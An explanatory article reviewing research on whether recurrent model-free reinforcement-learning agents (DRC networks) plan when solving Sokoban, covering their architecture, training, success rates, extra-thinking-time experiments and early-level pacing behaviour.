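# Planning in recurrent model-free agents trained on Sokoban

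## Sokoban, model-free training and the agent's network

Planning ordinarily means working out a course of action before taking it. To make computer programs plan in puzzles and board games, programmers have usually given them a model of the game and a search procedure that uses the model to try out moves before making any. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind used neither, and trained a neural network by reward alone to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The trained network failed on only about 1% of new puzzles of ordinary difficulty, and it solved more of the difficult ones when the researchers gave it extra time before its first move.

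Two later groups examined the internals of networks of the same design to look for plans. One group is at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, and the other is mostly at the University of Cambridge. The FAR.AI group is motivated by AI safety. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that knowing how a network plans, and toward what goal, could help people detect a network that has learned a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The Sokoban network is convenient to study first because it is small but good at a task that seems to require foresight.

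### The puzzle and its levels

Sokoban (Japanese for "warehouse keeper") dates from the early 1980s. The player moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time, on a grid of walls and floor. Walking into a box pushes it one square further, as long as no wall or other box is in the way. The player cannot pull boxes. To solve a level, the player has to get every box onto a marked target square, and any box can go on any target.

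Sokoban is hard because the player can't pull boxes. To push a box left, the player has to stand on its right, so a box in a corner can never be moved out, because the squares the player would push from are walls. Two boxes side by side against a wall are also stuck. A single box against a long wall can slide along it but never leave it, so the level is lost if no target lies beside that wall. Players call such an unsolvable position a deadlock. Some deadlocks are harder to spot, as when a box on the nearest target blocks the only way to another target. The game doesn't indicate that a deadlock has occurred and continues until time runs out.

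*Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (Culberson, 1997) proves that deciding whether a Sokoban level has a solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest in the class, because every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it efficiently. The proof builds a Sokoban level that simulates a computer with a finite memory tape. Arrangements of boxes and corridors store the machine's state and the symbols on its tape, and the player must follow the machine's steps to avoid getting a box stuck. The level has a solution exactly when the machine halts and accepts its input. A fast method for solving all Sokoban levels would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, and few computer scientists expect one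 to exist.

The theorem is about boards of any size and does not show that the small levels in this research are hard. A player and four identical boxes can be arranged on 64 open squares in about 38 million ways, few enough for a computer to enumerate. Taufeeque and colleagues used A\*, a standard search algorithm, to find shortest solutions in between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level on one processor. The levels are demanding for a neural network because it has to choose each move with a small, fixed amount of computation, on a layout of walls that did not occur in its training.

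Those levels come from Boxoban, a public set that DeepMind released. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) describe the set in *boxoban levels*. Every level is a 10-by-10 grid with four boxes and four targets, and the outermost squares are always wall, which leaves an 8-by-8 area to play on. The *unfiltered* levels, 900,000 of them for training, come straight from a random generator. To make the *medium* set, the team trained a one-layer version of their network, wiped its memory after every move, and kept newly generated levels that it failed in all of ten attempts. That agent solved around 95% of unfiltered levels. The medium set has 450,000 levels for training and 50,000 for evaluation. For the *hard* set, the team trained a three-layer network on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%, then took the first 3,332 levels from a separate medium batch that this network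 also failed ten times.

So "hard" means hard for an earlier network of the same family, not necessarily that a level has more boxes or a longer solution. The unfiltered set contains some difficult levels too. The agent used to filter the medium set could carry nothing over from one move to the next, so that set probably leans toward levels where memory between moves helps. This matters when interpreting the improvement of a network with memory on medium levels after extra time to compute.

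Random play almost never solves a level, so an agent rewarded only for complete solutions would have almost nothing to learn from. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the source of the level generator, therefore also rewards partial progress. The agent receives +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and a small penalty for every step. The −1 stops the agent from collecting points by repeatedly pushing the same box on and off a target, and the step penalty favours quick solutions. Levels end after 120 steps, even if unsolved.

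### Learning from reward alone

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives MuZero as an example of an agent that plans over an explicit model. MuZero learns a model of its environment and applies Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that grows a tree of possible continuations, to that model. The model and the search are separate parts that a programmer can point to.

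Some agents fall between MuZero and a plain network because planning is partly built into them. Their designers structure the network like a known algorithm, such as tree search or a simulation of the next few moves, and training fills in the details. Guez and colleagues wanted to see how well a network could do without that structure. They kept convolution, which suits anything on a grid, and recurrence, which suits anything that unfolds over time, and otherwise relied on size and training. The term *model-free* describes the design and training objective of an agent like theirs, but something like a model of the game could still form inside the network during training.

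The training method is actor-critic reinforcement learning. At each step the network computes a policy $\pi$, which is a probability for each action, and a value $v$, which is an estimate of the reward still to come. Later rewards count for less: all three groups multiply a reward $k$ steps ahead by $0.97^k$. After the agent has played a stretch of moves, the training program compares the return $g_t$ that followed each action $a_t$ with the estimate $v_t$, and shifts the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction

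$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t).$$

Training makes $a_t$ more likely in similar situations if the return exceeded the estimate and less likely if it fell short. It also moves the value estimate toward the returns. All three groups used a version of this called IMPALA, in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and a correction accounts for copies running on slightly outdated weights. The training program traces the effect of the weights back through 20 steps of play, so it can reinforce a computation that begins early and helps some moves later. The procedure does not train the network to predict the next board or to write out a route.

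### One move through DRC(3,3)

The DeepMind team called its design Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a standard recurrent unit with a memory, the *cell state* $c$, and learned gates that control what enters the memory, what stays there and what the unit passes on as its output $h$. In DRC's convolutional LSTMs, or ConvLSTMs, $c$ and $h$ are grids that match the board, with 32 channels each, so each layer holds 64 numbers for every square. A layer updates a square from the contents of that square and its eight neighbours, using the same 3-by-3 weights for every square. DRC(D,N) stacks D of these layers and runs the stack N times per move, and each run is called a *tick*. Most of the research concerns DRC(3,3).

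A move begins with the encoder, two convolutional layers that turn the picture of the board into a grid $e_t$ with 32 channels. The three ConvLSTM layers then run in order, and the whole pass repeats twice more with the same $e_t$. Write $s$ for the full state, $(c_1, c_2, c_3, h_1, h_2, h_3)$, and $f_\theta$ for one pass through the stack. Then

$$s_t = f_\theta(f_\theta(f_\theta(s_{t-1}, e_t), e_t), e_t),$$

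and in general $f_\theta$ applies N times. Each layer has its own weights, but a layer uses the same weights on every tick, so extra ticks add computation without adding parameters. The state also survives the move: $s_t$ is the starting point for the next one. Whatever the network has half worked out by the time it has to act, it can go on with afterwards.

Inside tick $n$, layer $d$ receives the encoded board, the new output of the layer below and its own output from the previous tick. Each gate $k$ combines them by convolution (written $*$) and adds a constant:

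$$z_k = W_{ke} * e_t + W_{k1} * h_{d-1}^{n} + W_{k2} * h_d^{n-1} + b_k.$$

The layer then computes

$$f = \sigma(z_f), \quad i = \sigma(z_i), \quad o = \sigma(z_o), \quad g = \tanh(z_g),$$

$$c_d^n = f \odot c_d^{n-1} + i \odot g, \qquad h_d^n = o \odot \tanh(c_d^n).$$

Here $\sigma$ maps a number to the range 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it to the range −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The forget gate $f$ (unrelated to $f_\theta$) sets how much of the old memory is kept. The input gate $i$ sets how much of the new candidate $g$ is added, and the output gate $o$ sets how much of the memory passes into $h$.

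FAR.AI's network follows these equations except that its output gate uses $\tanh$ where DeepMind's uses $\sigma$, so the gate can flip the sign of what the memory holds as well as scale it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) writes $i$ for the candidate, which is $g$ above, and $j$ for the input gate.

The first layer has no layer beneath it, so it takes the last layer's output from the previous tick. A mechanism called *pool-and-inject* takes the mean and the maximum of each channel over the whole board, mixes them linearly and feeds the result back to the layer on the next tick. In DeepMind's version, every square receives the same copy. An extra channel marks the edge of the board with ones along the border and zeros inside. Guez and colleagues found that neither pool-and-inject nor the connection from last layer to first was essential to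 playing well. Without pool-and-inject, the agent learned more slowly at first but ended up equally good. Without the connection from last layer to first, results varied more between training runs and were slightly worse.

After the third tick, the network flattens the last layer's output into a list of numbers and feeds it to a layer of 256 units, from which it computes the action probabilities and the value. DeepMind's version also feeds the encoded board to this layer. Because of the flattening, this final part works for only one board size, although the convolutional layers could run on a grid of any size.

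The network performs nine computations in sequence per move, one for each of its three layers on each of three ticks. Layer 2 uses layer 1's output from the same tick, layer 3 uses layer 2's, and layer 1 uses layer 3's from the previous tick. Each update uses a 3-by-3 kernel, which reaches only adjacent squares, so information can spread at most one square per update and nine squares per move. Information carried only by a single layer's own earlier output spreads at most one square per tick, or three per move.

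Nine steps are just enough to cross a ten-square board in a straight line. A box's route around several walls can be much longer, and a network that built such a route square by square would need more than one move to finish it. Pooling and the encoder both give faster access to distant information, but neither transmits a route. Pooling spreads a summary of the whole board at once, but the mean and maximum leave out where anything was. The encoder widens the view of the board itself. Taufeeque and colleagues calculate that in FAR.AI's network, the encoder and a gate's kernel together cover a 9-by-9 patch of the picture. Information about walls and targets a few squares away is therefore available immediately, while the network's own intermediate results have to travel. This gives some reason to expect that extra ticks before the first move would help, whether or not those results amount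 to a plan.

### Three trained networks

The three groups each trained their own DRC(3,3), and the networks differ in ways that matter for comparing results.

| | DeepMind, 2019 | FAR.AI, 2024 | Cambridge-led group, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 80×80 colour image, 8×8 pixels per square | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square | 8×8 grid of symbols, outer wall left out |
| Actions | five | four moves | four moves, or stay put |
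| Training steps | up to 2 billion | 2.003 billion | 250 million |
| Step penalty as printed | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

FAR.AI's network has 1.29 million parameters, compared with the 2.04 million given in DeepMind's paper. The DeepMind team confirmed to Taufeeque and colleagues that the two networks are of comparable size and that some of the published counts were typos. About 0.8 million of the FAR.AI network's parameters are in the final part, which turns the flattened grid into an action and a value. The three recurrent layers, where any planning would have to happen, have roughly 150,000 each.

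Reproducing the 2019 training took FAR.AI some effort. Its learning curves for DRC(3,3) are compatible with DeepMind's, but its curves for the one-layer DRC(1,1) are not, and its training was less stable. FAR.AI released its network, which the 2025 FAR.AI paper analyzes. The Cambridge-led group's agent had an eighth as much training, and its input explicitly labels each square as one of seven things, such as a wall or a box on a target. A result found in both networks is therefore not an accident of one training run or one way of representing the board.

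However, the two later lines of work are not fully independent. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI co-wrote both FAR.AI papers and the Cambridge-led one, and the 2024 FAR.AI paper adapted part of its method for reading plans from the Cambridge-led group.

The published step penalty differs between papers. It is 0.1 in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and both FAR.AI papers, but 0.01 in the papers by Guez and colleagues and Bush and colleagues, even though Guez and colleagues write that they follow the 2017 reward scheme. The published scores show that FAR.AI used 0.1. A perfect game earns 14 points before penalties, four for the boxes and ten for finishing. FAR.AI's network solved 99.3% of unfiltered test levels with an average score of 10.52, so it lost about 3.4 points per level to the penalty. At 0.1 per step, that is about 34 steps, a normal length for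 a solution. At 0.01 it would be 340 steps, far beyond the limit of 120. For the other two networks, the 0.01 could be a real difference or an error carried over from one paper to the next.

This matters because the penalty lowers the return of an agent that takes extra steps to gain computing time. Discounting lowers it too. With a discount of 0.97, the +10 for finishing is worth about 4 points from thirty steps away, and delaying it by one more step reduces that value by roughly 0.12, so stalling substantially lowers the return under either penalty.

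### What would count as planning

The groups also differ in what they mean by planning, and part of the disagreement about this agent comes down to that.

Guez and colleagues use an agent's behaviour to judge whether it plans. Many textbook definitions require an agent to consult a model of the future, which would exclude a model-free agent from the start. They challenge these definitions by imagining a network that has learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly, and asking whether its inner workings alone would justify denying that it plans. They look instead for three abilities that a planner ought to have. It should generalize to new situations in a space too large to memorize, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to compute. However, something other than planning might produce the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues raise this objection, asking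 whether the agent really plans or has only learned a complicated set of rules of thumb.

The researchers' own standard concerns what happens inside the agent. They say an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. This is close to the usual definition in reinforcement learning, except that the agent can predict consequences without an explicit model. To show that the agent forms plans, the researchers try to read future moves from its activations. To show that the plans influence behaviour, they edit the plans and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Evaluation is the hardest condition to test, and they count it as evidence if the agent avoids bad plans or improves them. That is a fairly generous test, since a process that repaired a blocked route by some fixed rule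 might pass it without evaluating any plans.

Taufeeque and colleagues ask separately whether the network has a *causally represented plan* and whether it performs *search*. A causally represented plan requires that a simple model, such as a linear one, can predict the agent's future actions from its current activations with reasonable accuracy, and that changing those activations changes the agent's later actions as the model predicts. They define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value.

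An agent could have a plan without searching for one if it stored a finished route for every level and looked it up. A researcher could read the route from its memory and redirect the agent by altering it, so the agent would pass the test for a causally represented plan even though it never compared two options. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues add that a process counts as search only if it has a representation of states, a transition model that gives the states reachable by each action, a heuristic for choosing which states to explore, and a value function for choosing among the resulting plans. Bush and colleagues' evaluation condition falls between the two FAR.AI tests, which is why the same network can count as a planner in one paper while other researchers hesitate to say that it searches.

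## Behavioural tests: success rates, generalization and extra thinking time

Guez and colleagues tested only their network's behaviour. They counted how many unseen levels it solved, reduced its training data, gave it more boxes than it had trained with, and let it run longer before its first move. FAR.AI later repeated the last test on ten times as many levels, which shows the effect of the extra time much more clearly.

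### The 2019 ranking

The DeepMind team trained DRC(3,3) and six other networks on the unfiltered levels and tested them on unfiltered levels they had not seen.

| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network (CNN) | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
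| VIN | 12% | 56% |

The ResNet and the CNN are convolutional networks that have no memory, so they choose each move from the current board alone. The ResNet is deeper and has shortcut connections between its layers. The flat LSTM has three layers and three ticks, like DRC(3,3), but it compresses the board into a list of 200 numbers, so its memory has no spatial layout.

Researchers designed the other three with planning in mind. I2A, the agent from *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learns a model of the game, simulates some continuations and feeds them to the network that picks the move. ATreeC arranges its layers as a small search tree over possible actions. VIN (value iteration network) imitates a textbook planning method that repeatedly re-estimates how good each position is from its estimates for neighbouring positions.

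I2A's designers had reported 90%, but Guez and colleagues got 84% when they reran it in their own framework. They point to two differences. The original agent trained on freshly generated levels, so it could not overfit a fixed set, and its designers had trained its model of the game in advance, whereas the rerun agent learned its model during play. Even at 90%, I2A would rank below the plain CNN.

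Oddly, two networks built to resemble planning algorithms came last. The team tried 102 settings of VIN on Sokoban and reported the average of the best five, so lack of tuning is not an obvious explanation. VIN did well on mazes, the kind of problem it was designed for. After a million steps it solved 80% of 32-by-32 mazes, compared with 30% for DRC(3,3), which only later moved slightly ahead, by 99% to 97%. VIN's structure may have helped so much less in Sokoban because every push changes the map, whereas a maze stays the same while the agent walks through it.

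The ResNet cannot continue a computation from one move to the next, yet it solved 96% of the levels. A high success rate on unfiltered levels is therefore weak evidence that a network works out a plan over several moves. FAR.AI's replication supports this. Its ResNet solved 97.9% of unfiltered test levels, against 99.3% for its DRC(3,3). The gap was much wider on harder sets, with the ResNet solving 59.4% of medium levels and 26.2% of hard ones, while the DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% and 42.8%.

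Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the first version of FAR.AI's paper, plotted the scores of the ResNet and DRC(3,3) at many points in training and found that they follow the same curve. A ResNet and a DRC that do equally well on unfiltered levels also do about equally well on harder ones. DRC(3,3)'s lead on harder levels therefore reflects its better overall performance rather than a special advantage of recurrence on difficult puzzles.

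Repeated ticks were not essential either. DRC(9,1), with nine layers and one tick, learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) but ended up about level with it on unfiltered puzzles. When both were trained on medium levels instead, DRC(9,1) reached 94% and DRC(3,3) reached 91.5%. One layer repeated nine times did worse than both. All of these versions carry their memory from move to move, so the comparison tests how to arrange computation within a move and provides little evidence about the value of memory between moves.

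### What has matched or beaten it since

The ranking is now seven years old, and DRC's record was for networks that play without a separate search. Even in 2019, DRC did not have the best result on the hardest levels. DRC(9,1) solved 80% of the hard set in less than 48 minutes of evaluation, while Levin Tree Search, a conventional search algorithm guided by a small DRC, solved 94% in ten hours.

Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) still called DRC the state of the art on Sokoban, but their agent, Thinker, learned faster. It learns both a model of the game and how to use it. Before every real move it takes 19 imaginary ones inside the model, and it can return to the real position at any point to try something else. Thinker solved 88% of levels after 20 million frames and 95% after 50 million, compared with 80% and 93% for the original DRC. The other agents tested, including MuZero and DreamerV3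 (which also learns a model), solved at most 45% after 50 million. However, Thinker takes a lot of computation to run, and Chung and colleagues stopped training at 50 million frames, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have ended above DRC's 99%.

Not all later methods match DRC's performance. The agent in *Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks* (2025) solved 46% of Boxoban test levels when it called its policy once per target. With added search and 36,000 policy calls, it solved over 90%, but these solutions averaged about 215 steps, while DRC is allowed only 120.

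Two papers from September 2026 return to recurrent networks. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained agents modelled on DRC that make a single pass through their layers per move, so computation repeats only from one move to the next. As a control, which the 2019 ranking lacked, they trained matching agents without memory between moves and gave them about the same computation per move. The agents with memory scored higher at every budget they tried. They also needed fewer layers, and stopped improving at two to four, while the agents without memory still gained from more.

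*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) reports a transformer that clearly beats DRC(3,3) on Boxoban when neither agent has memory between moves. The transformer has about half the parameters. It applies the same block up to 16 times to one board, and stops when its choice of move settles. It was designed without memory between moves, and the researchers removed DRC's memory for a controlled comparison. The result shows that looping a transformer works well within a single move, but it doesn't show that the transformer is better than DRC as Guez and colleagues designed it.

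Thinker learned Sokoban faster than DRC(3,3), at least over the first 50 million frames. DRC's final score on unfiltered levels has been harder to beat, partly because a score of 99% leaves little room for improvement.

### Fewer levels and more boxes

An agent could do well on new levels because it has seen so many similar ones. To test this, Guez and colleagues trained agents on only 10,000 or 1,000 different levels, instead of 900,000, and let them replay the levels many times. They measured the generalization gap, which is the share of training levels solved minus the share of test levels solved.

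With 10,000 levels, the gap was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for the one-layer DRC(1,1). The bigger network overfitted less, although more capacity is traditionally expected to make memorizing easier. The same pattern appeared when the team trained both networks to copy an expert's moves, so it isn't limited to learning from reward. With only 1,000 levels, the agents solved a smaller share of even their training levels. Guez and colleagues suspect that a large set helps an agent get started because it contains enough easy levels to succeed on early.

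This fits the idea that DRC(3,3) computes its solutions instead of recalling them, but the comparison changes several things at once. DRC(3,3) has more layers than DRC(1,1), about 300,000 more parameters and roughly three times the computation per move. DRC(1,1) can't serve as a control without planning, because it too carries memory between moves and benefits from extra thinking time.

In another test, agents trained only on four-box levels played levels with up to seven boxes on a board of the same size. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3)'s success rate fell by 3.5 percentage points but stayed above 90%, while DRC(1,1)'s fell by 18.5 points to below 80%. The 2017 paper on I2A had reported a 34-point drop in the same setup.

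A network that had memorized typical four-box arrangements should have done much worse here, so the small drop in performance is good evidence that DRC(3,3) learned something general about boxes. Convolution may partly explain this result. It uses the same weights at every square, so whatever a layer has learned about pushing a box also applies to a fifth or seventh box, whether or not the network plans.

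### Extra time before the first move

The most direct test of planning in the 2019 paper gave a trained network extra time to compute before acting. For up to ten steps at the start of a level, the researchers replaced the agent's chosen action with a no-op, which leaves the game unchanged. During these steps the network's hidden state kept changing, but its weights stayed fixed and it received no new information. The agent then played normally.

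DRC networks solved about 5 percentage points more medium levels with extra thinking time. Guez and colleagues tested five separately trained networks on the same 5,000 levels. A flat one-layer LSTM did not improve with the extra time. The team concluded that DRC had learned a strategy that it refines by repeating the same step, as a planning algorithm does.

The LSTM control shows that not every recurrent network plays better after a few idle steps. It is not a very strong control, though, because the flat LSTMs were already poor at Sokoban, and a network that is far from solving a medium level may be unable to use extra time.

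FAR.AI's network lacks a no-op action, so the replication fed it the opening board repeatedly and discarded the moves it chose. With six of these thinking steps, the network makes its first move after 63 layer updates instead of the usual nine.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues ran this test on all 50,000 medium validation levels. The success rate rose from 76.6% with no thinking steps to a peak of 81.3% with six. Chance cannot explain this 4.7-point rise, because with so many levels the sampling error of each rate is only about 0.2 points. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, a summary for general readers, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) write that performance levels off or declines slightly beyond six steps. In the 2025 revision of the paper, Taufeeque and colleagues describe a slight drop beyond 16 steps.

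The third network, from Bush and colleagues, solves 97.3% of unfiltered test levels. They tested it with zero to five thinking steps on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels and confirmed that it also uses the extra time. The size of the effect depends on how long a network has trained. In FAR.AI's network, the effect appeared early in training, then kept growing on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones.

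The 4.7-point gain is FAR.AI's own result, measured with six thinking steps, but a later paper misreports it. In a passage about the 2019 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues write in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the success rate improves by 4.7% when the network receives the first observation ten times. The 2019 experiment went up to ten steps and found a gain of about 5 points, which Garriga-Alonso and colleagues give as 4.5. The later paper seems to have combined the two experiments. The mistake matters little because the curve is fairly flat between six and ten steps.

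The levelling-off is more important because it limits the comparison with a planning algorithm. Levin Tree Search or A\* can keep exploring and will solve more levels if given more time and memory, but DRC(3,3) gets nearly all of its improvement from six extra steps. One possible reason is that the network rarely sees the same board many times in a row during ordinary play, so training would not have taught it to keep its hidden state useful after 30 or 40 repeats.

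### Gains, losses and haste

A net gain of 4.7 points could mean that extra time helps a few levels and leaves the rest alone. In fact it changes the result on at least a third of them. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared every medium level with zero and with six thinking steps:

| Result with six thinking steps | Share of all levels |
|---|---|
| Solved, previously unsolved | 6.87% |
| Unsolved, previously solved | 2.23% |
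| Solved both times, higher return | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, lower return | 5.26% |
| Unsolved both times, same or higher return | 15.14% |
| Unsolved both times, lower return | 1.36% |

The top two rows give a net gain of 4.64 points, which matches the rise from 76.6% to 81.3%, allowing for rounding. The agent solved about 3,400 levels it had been failing (29% of them) and failed about 1,100 it had been solving (3% of them).

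Extra thinking time improves the agent's play on average, but not reliably. For every level the agent failed only when given extra time, there were three it solved only with extra time. Among levels solved both times, more than three times as many got a higher return with extra time as got a lower one. Anything that disturbs the network before its first move should change some results in both directions, because a slightly different opening can decide a difficult level. But if this were the only effect, gains and losses should roughly balance.

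To find out how thinking steps change the agent's play, Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI recorded when each box reached a target. Across all levels, thinking steps made every box arrive sooner. But on levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps and failed without any, the first three boxes arrived later. The researchers report that without extra time, the agent puts the first box on a target about four steps too early on these levels. It pushes an easy box first, which blocks another box or uses up a target that another box needed.

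The fourth box arrived sooner on the rescued levels, which Garriga-Alonso and colleagues take as further support for this explanation. This result is harder to interpret and less trustworthy than the delay of the early boxes, because the averages leave out any box that never reaches a target, and on these levels the agent without thinking time never had all four boxes in place at once.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that training may produce an agent that acts too soon because each step carries a 0.1-point penalty, so an agent can earn more on average by solving most levels quickly and occasionally ruining one. The published numbers support this for the levels the network trained on. It fails only 0.7% of unfiltered test levels, and solving a level instead of failing it is worth at most about 26 points, so rescuing every failure would add less than 0.2 points per level. Waiting six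 steps on every level would subtract 0.6 points, which would lower the average score unless waiting also shortened many of the other solutions. The thinking steps that the experimenters add carry no penalty, so they can reveal an ability that the agent doesn't fully use by itself.

Extra thinking time seems to help more on levels with longer solutions. The FAR.AI researchers sorted the medium levels by the fewest thinking steps the agent needed to solve them. On average, the shortest solution was longer for levels that needed more thinking steps. This is what one would expect if the network worked out a route step by step and took longer on long routes.

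But the sorting alone would produce some of this pattern. A level with a long solution gives the agent more chances to go wrong, so the agent is more likely to fail it at the first few settings and then solve it by chance at a later one. DRC(1,1) also solves more levels when given thinking steps, but the extra levels do not have longer solutions, so the trend for DRC(3,3) probably isn't just a product of the sorting. How much A\* has to search is a much poorer guide than solution length to which levels benefit.

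### Two levels played twice

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe individual levels from the medium validation set. They chose illustrative examples from the first ten of each kind, so the cases show what can happen but not how often it happens. Capital letters stand for boxes, and lowercase letters stand for the targets where the best solution puts those boxes.

On level 18, the agent without thinking time first pushes box C one square to the right. It then goes back and pushes box A towards target a, but by then box B can no longer reach target b. The agent still pushes C and D onto their targets, then mostly stays where it is. When given six thinking steps, the agent pushes A onto a before moving C. B can then get through, and the agent solves the level.

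C ends up on its target in both attempts, and no single push looks like a mistake; the only error is the order of the pushes. To avoid it, the agent needs some sensitivity to how moving C affects B's later path, which it has after 63 layer updates but not after nine.

On level 153, by contrast, thinking time lowers the agent's return, although it solves the level either way. Without thinking time, the agent pushes C part of the way, places A and B, finishes C on its way back down and ends with D. After six thinking steps, it starts with B instead and then has to walk all the way back to A before continuing with C and D. If the network were comparing complete solutions by their length, more time should not have made it switch to the longer one. Thinking can also make the agent fail a level it would otherwise solve. On one level from a collection outside Boxoban, Taufeeque and colleagues found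 that the agent succeeded with 0 to 16 thinking steps and failed with 32 or more.

### A rule of thumb that takes time to settle

We would expect all these results from a planner, but a simpler process could also produce them. For example, the network could have learned to mark the squares from which a box can never reach a target, and the agent could then just push the nearest box towards the nearest target while avoiding marked squares. The network could recognize corners immediately, but a stretch of wall with no target along it would take longer, because the marks would have to spread from the corners one square at a time.

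Such an agent would make fatal pushes at the start of a level, while the marks were still incomplete, and fewer if it had extra thinking time. It would stop improving once the marks had finished spreading. It would also handle unfamiliar layouts and seven boxes, since the rule doesn't depend on the layout or the number of boxes. Yet it would never represent a sequence of future moves or compare courses of action. This rule would not get the order right on level 18, but a similar rule about which target to fill first might.

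The flat LSTM's failure to improve doesn't rule out this explanation, because a flat network has no grid on which marks could spread. The greater benefit on longer levels doesn't rule it out either, because those levels often have more for the marks to cover. Success rates can show that DRC(3,3) performs a useful computation that takes several steps. Whether that computation produces a plan depends on what the network's hidden state contains during those steps. The later studies found that it contains predictions of future box moves, which become longer and more accurate with each thinking step.

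## Observed behaviour: pacing at the start of a level

In FAR.AI's experiments on thinking time, the researchers paused the game while the network kept computing. They then noticed that the agent sometimes delays on its own. On one medium level, it walks back and forth between the same few squares before it touches a box, and then solves the puzzle. When given six thinking steps first, it goes straight to the first box and finishes in fewer moves. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque and colleagues describe this kind of opening as pacing, as if the agent were giving itself more time to compute.

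To count such episodes, the group looked for cycles, which are sequences of moves that return the player and every box to their positions at an earlier step. One step left and one step right is enough. The agent loses 0.1 points per step and the board ends up unchanged, but the agent's hidden state is different. A four-step cycle adds 36 layer updates before the agent faces the same decision again.

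Pacing could be an accident of inefficient walking, with some detours happening to end where they began. It could also be a delay that training reinforced because the extra computation leads to better pushes. If pacing is an accident, cycles should have little to do with the progress of the network's plan, and extra thinking time should not remove them. If it is a learned delay, cycles should occur when the plan is unfinished and disappear when the network gets the same thinking time in some other way.

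### Can a costly delay pay?

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent has a 70% chance of solving a level if it acts at once and an 80% chance if it first paces for four steps. Pacing adds 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 points in step penalties but raises the expected reward for finishing the level by 0.1 × 10 = 1 point, a net gain of 0.6 points. To break even, pacing must raise the chance of solving the level by four percentage points. On a level that the agent already solves 99% of the time, pacing could raise the expected reward for finishing by at most 0.1 points, so it would reduce the total reward.

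Discounting makes pacing less attractive. If a solution takes 30 steps and a failed level runs to the limit of 120 steps, solving the level is worth about 2.0 discounted points without pacing and 1.4 with it, while failing is worth about −3.2. These figures ignore the rewards for individual boxes. Four steps of pacing then raise the expected return only if they increase the chance of success from 70% to more than about 79%.

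Few levels offer a gain that large, since even on medium levels the average gain from thinking steps is only about half as large. Training could therefore favour pacing only on levels where the first pushes are risky and the network has not yet determined which ones are safe.

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) analyzes this trade-off in general. It proves that an optimal agent never uses "thought actions", which change the agent's internal state but not the game or the reward. If the agent takes $k$ thought actions before behaving in a way worth $v$, the discount factor $\gamma$ reduces that value to $\gamma^k v$, so the agent would do better to behave that way immediately.

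An agent that is still learning is in a different position. Write $s$ for the state of the game and $\tau'$ for the internal state that a thought leads to. Policy improvement, the step in which training switches to whatever action currently looks best, selects the thought when

$$\gamma\, v(s, \tau') > q(s, \tau, a) \quad \text{for every ordinary action } a,$$

where $\tau$ is the present internal state and $q$ is the value of taking $a$ now. In words, the agent must already play better from $\tau'$ than from $\tau$, by enough to cover the delay. It stops thinking when one more step no longer brings enough improvement. In an example with ten squares in a row, the agent starts out walking the wrong way in one internal state and the right way in the other. It first learns to switch states and then walk. With more training it learns to walk the right way from both, and the switching disappears.

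Pacing probably survives two billion steps of training because DRC(3,3) cannot attach the best action to every internal state, as the agent in the proof can. It has nine layer updates in which to choose its first move, and if finding a safe push takes more than nine, no amount of training will let it act well immediately. Hanna and Corrado suggest that limited capacity might make thinking more useful, but they leave the question to later research.

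Two of their assumptions also fit Sokoban imperfectly. They exclude negative rewards, because an agent could otherwise use thoughts just to put off a penalty. Sokoban does penalise each step, but pacing can't put off that penalty because pacing steps incur it too. Their main model also has the agent either think or act, while DRC's hidden state changes on every move, so the agent can think as it walks towards the first box, without taking extra steps. Pacing is therefore worth the step penalty only when the agent has no useful move that is also safe.

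### When cycles happen

On medium levels, the FAR.AI researchers found 13,702 cycles after merging overlapping ones. Most begin in the first five steps. The delay explanation predicts this because the network starts each level with no stored work on it.

The timing alone is weak evidence, though. The agent can't pull a box back to where it was, so cycles happen almost entirely while it is walking, and it always has some walking to do before its first push. Cycles caused by clumsy walking might therefore also appear early.

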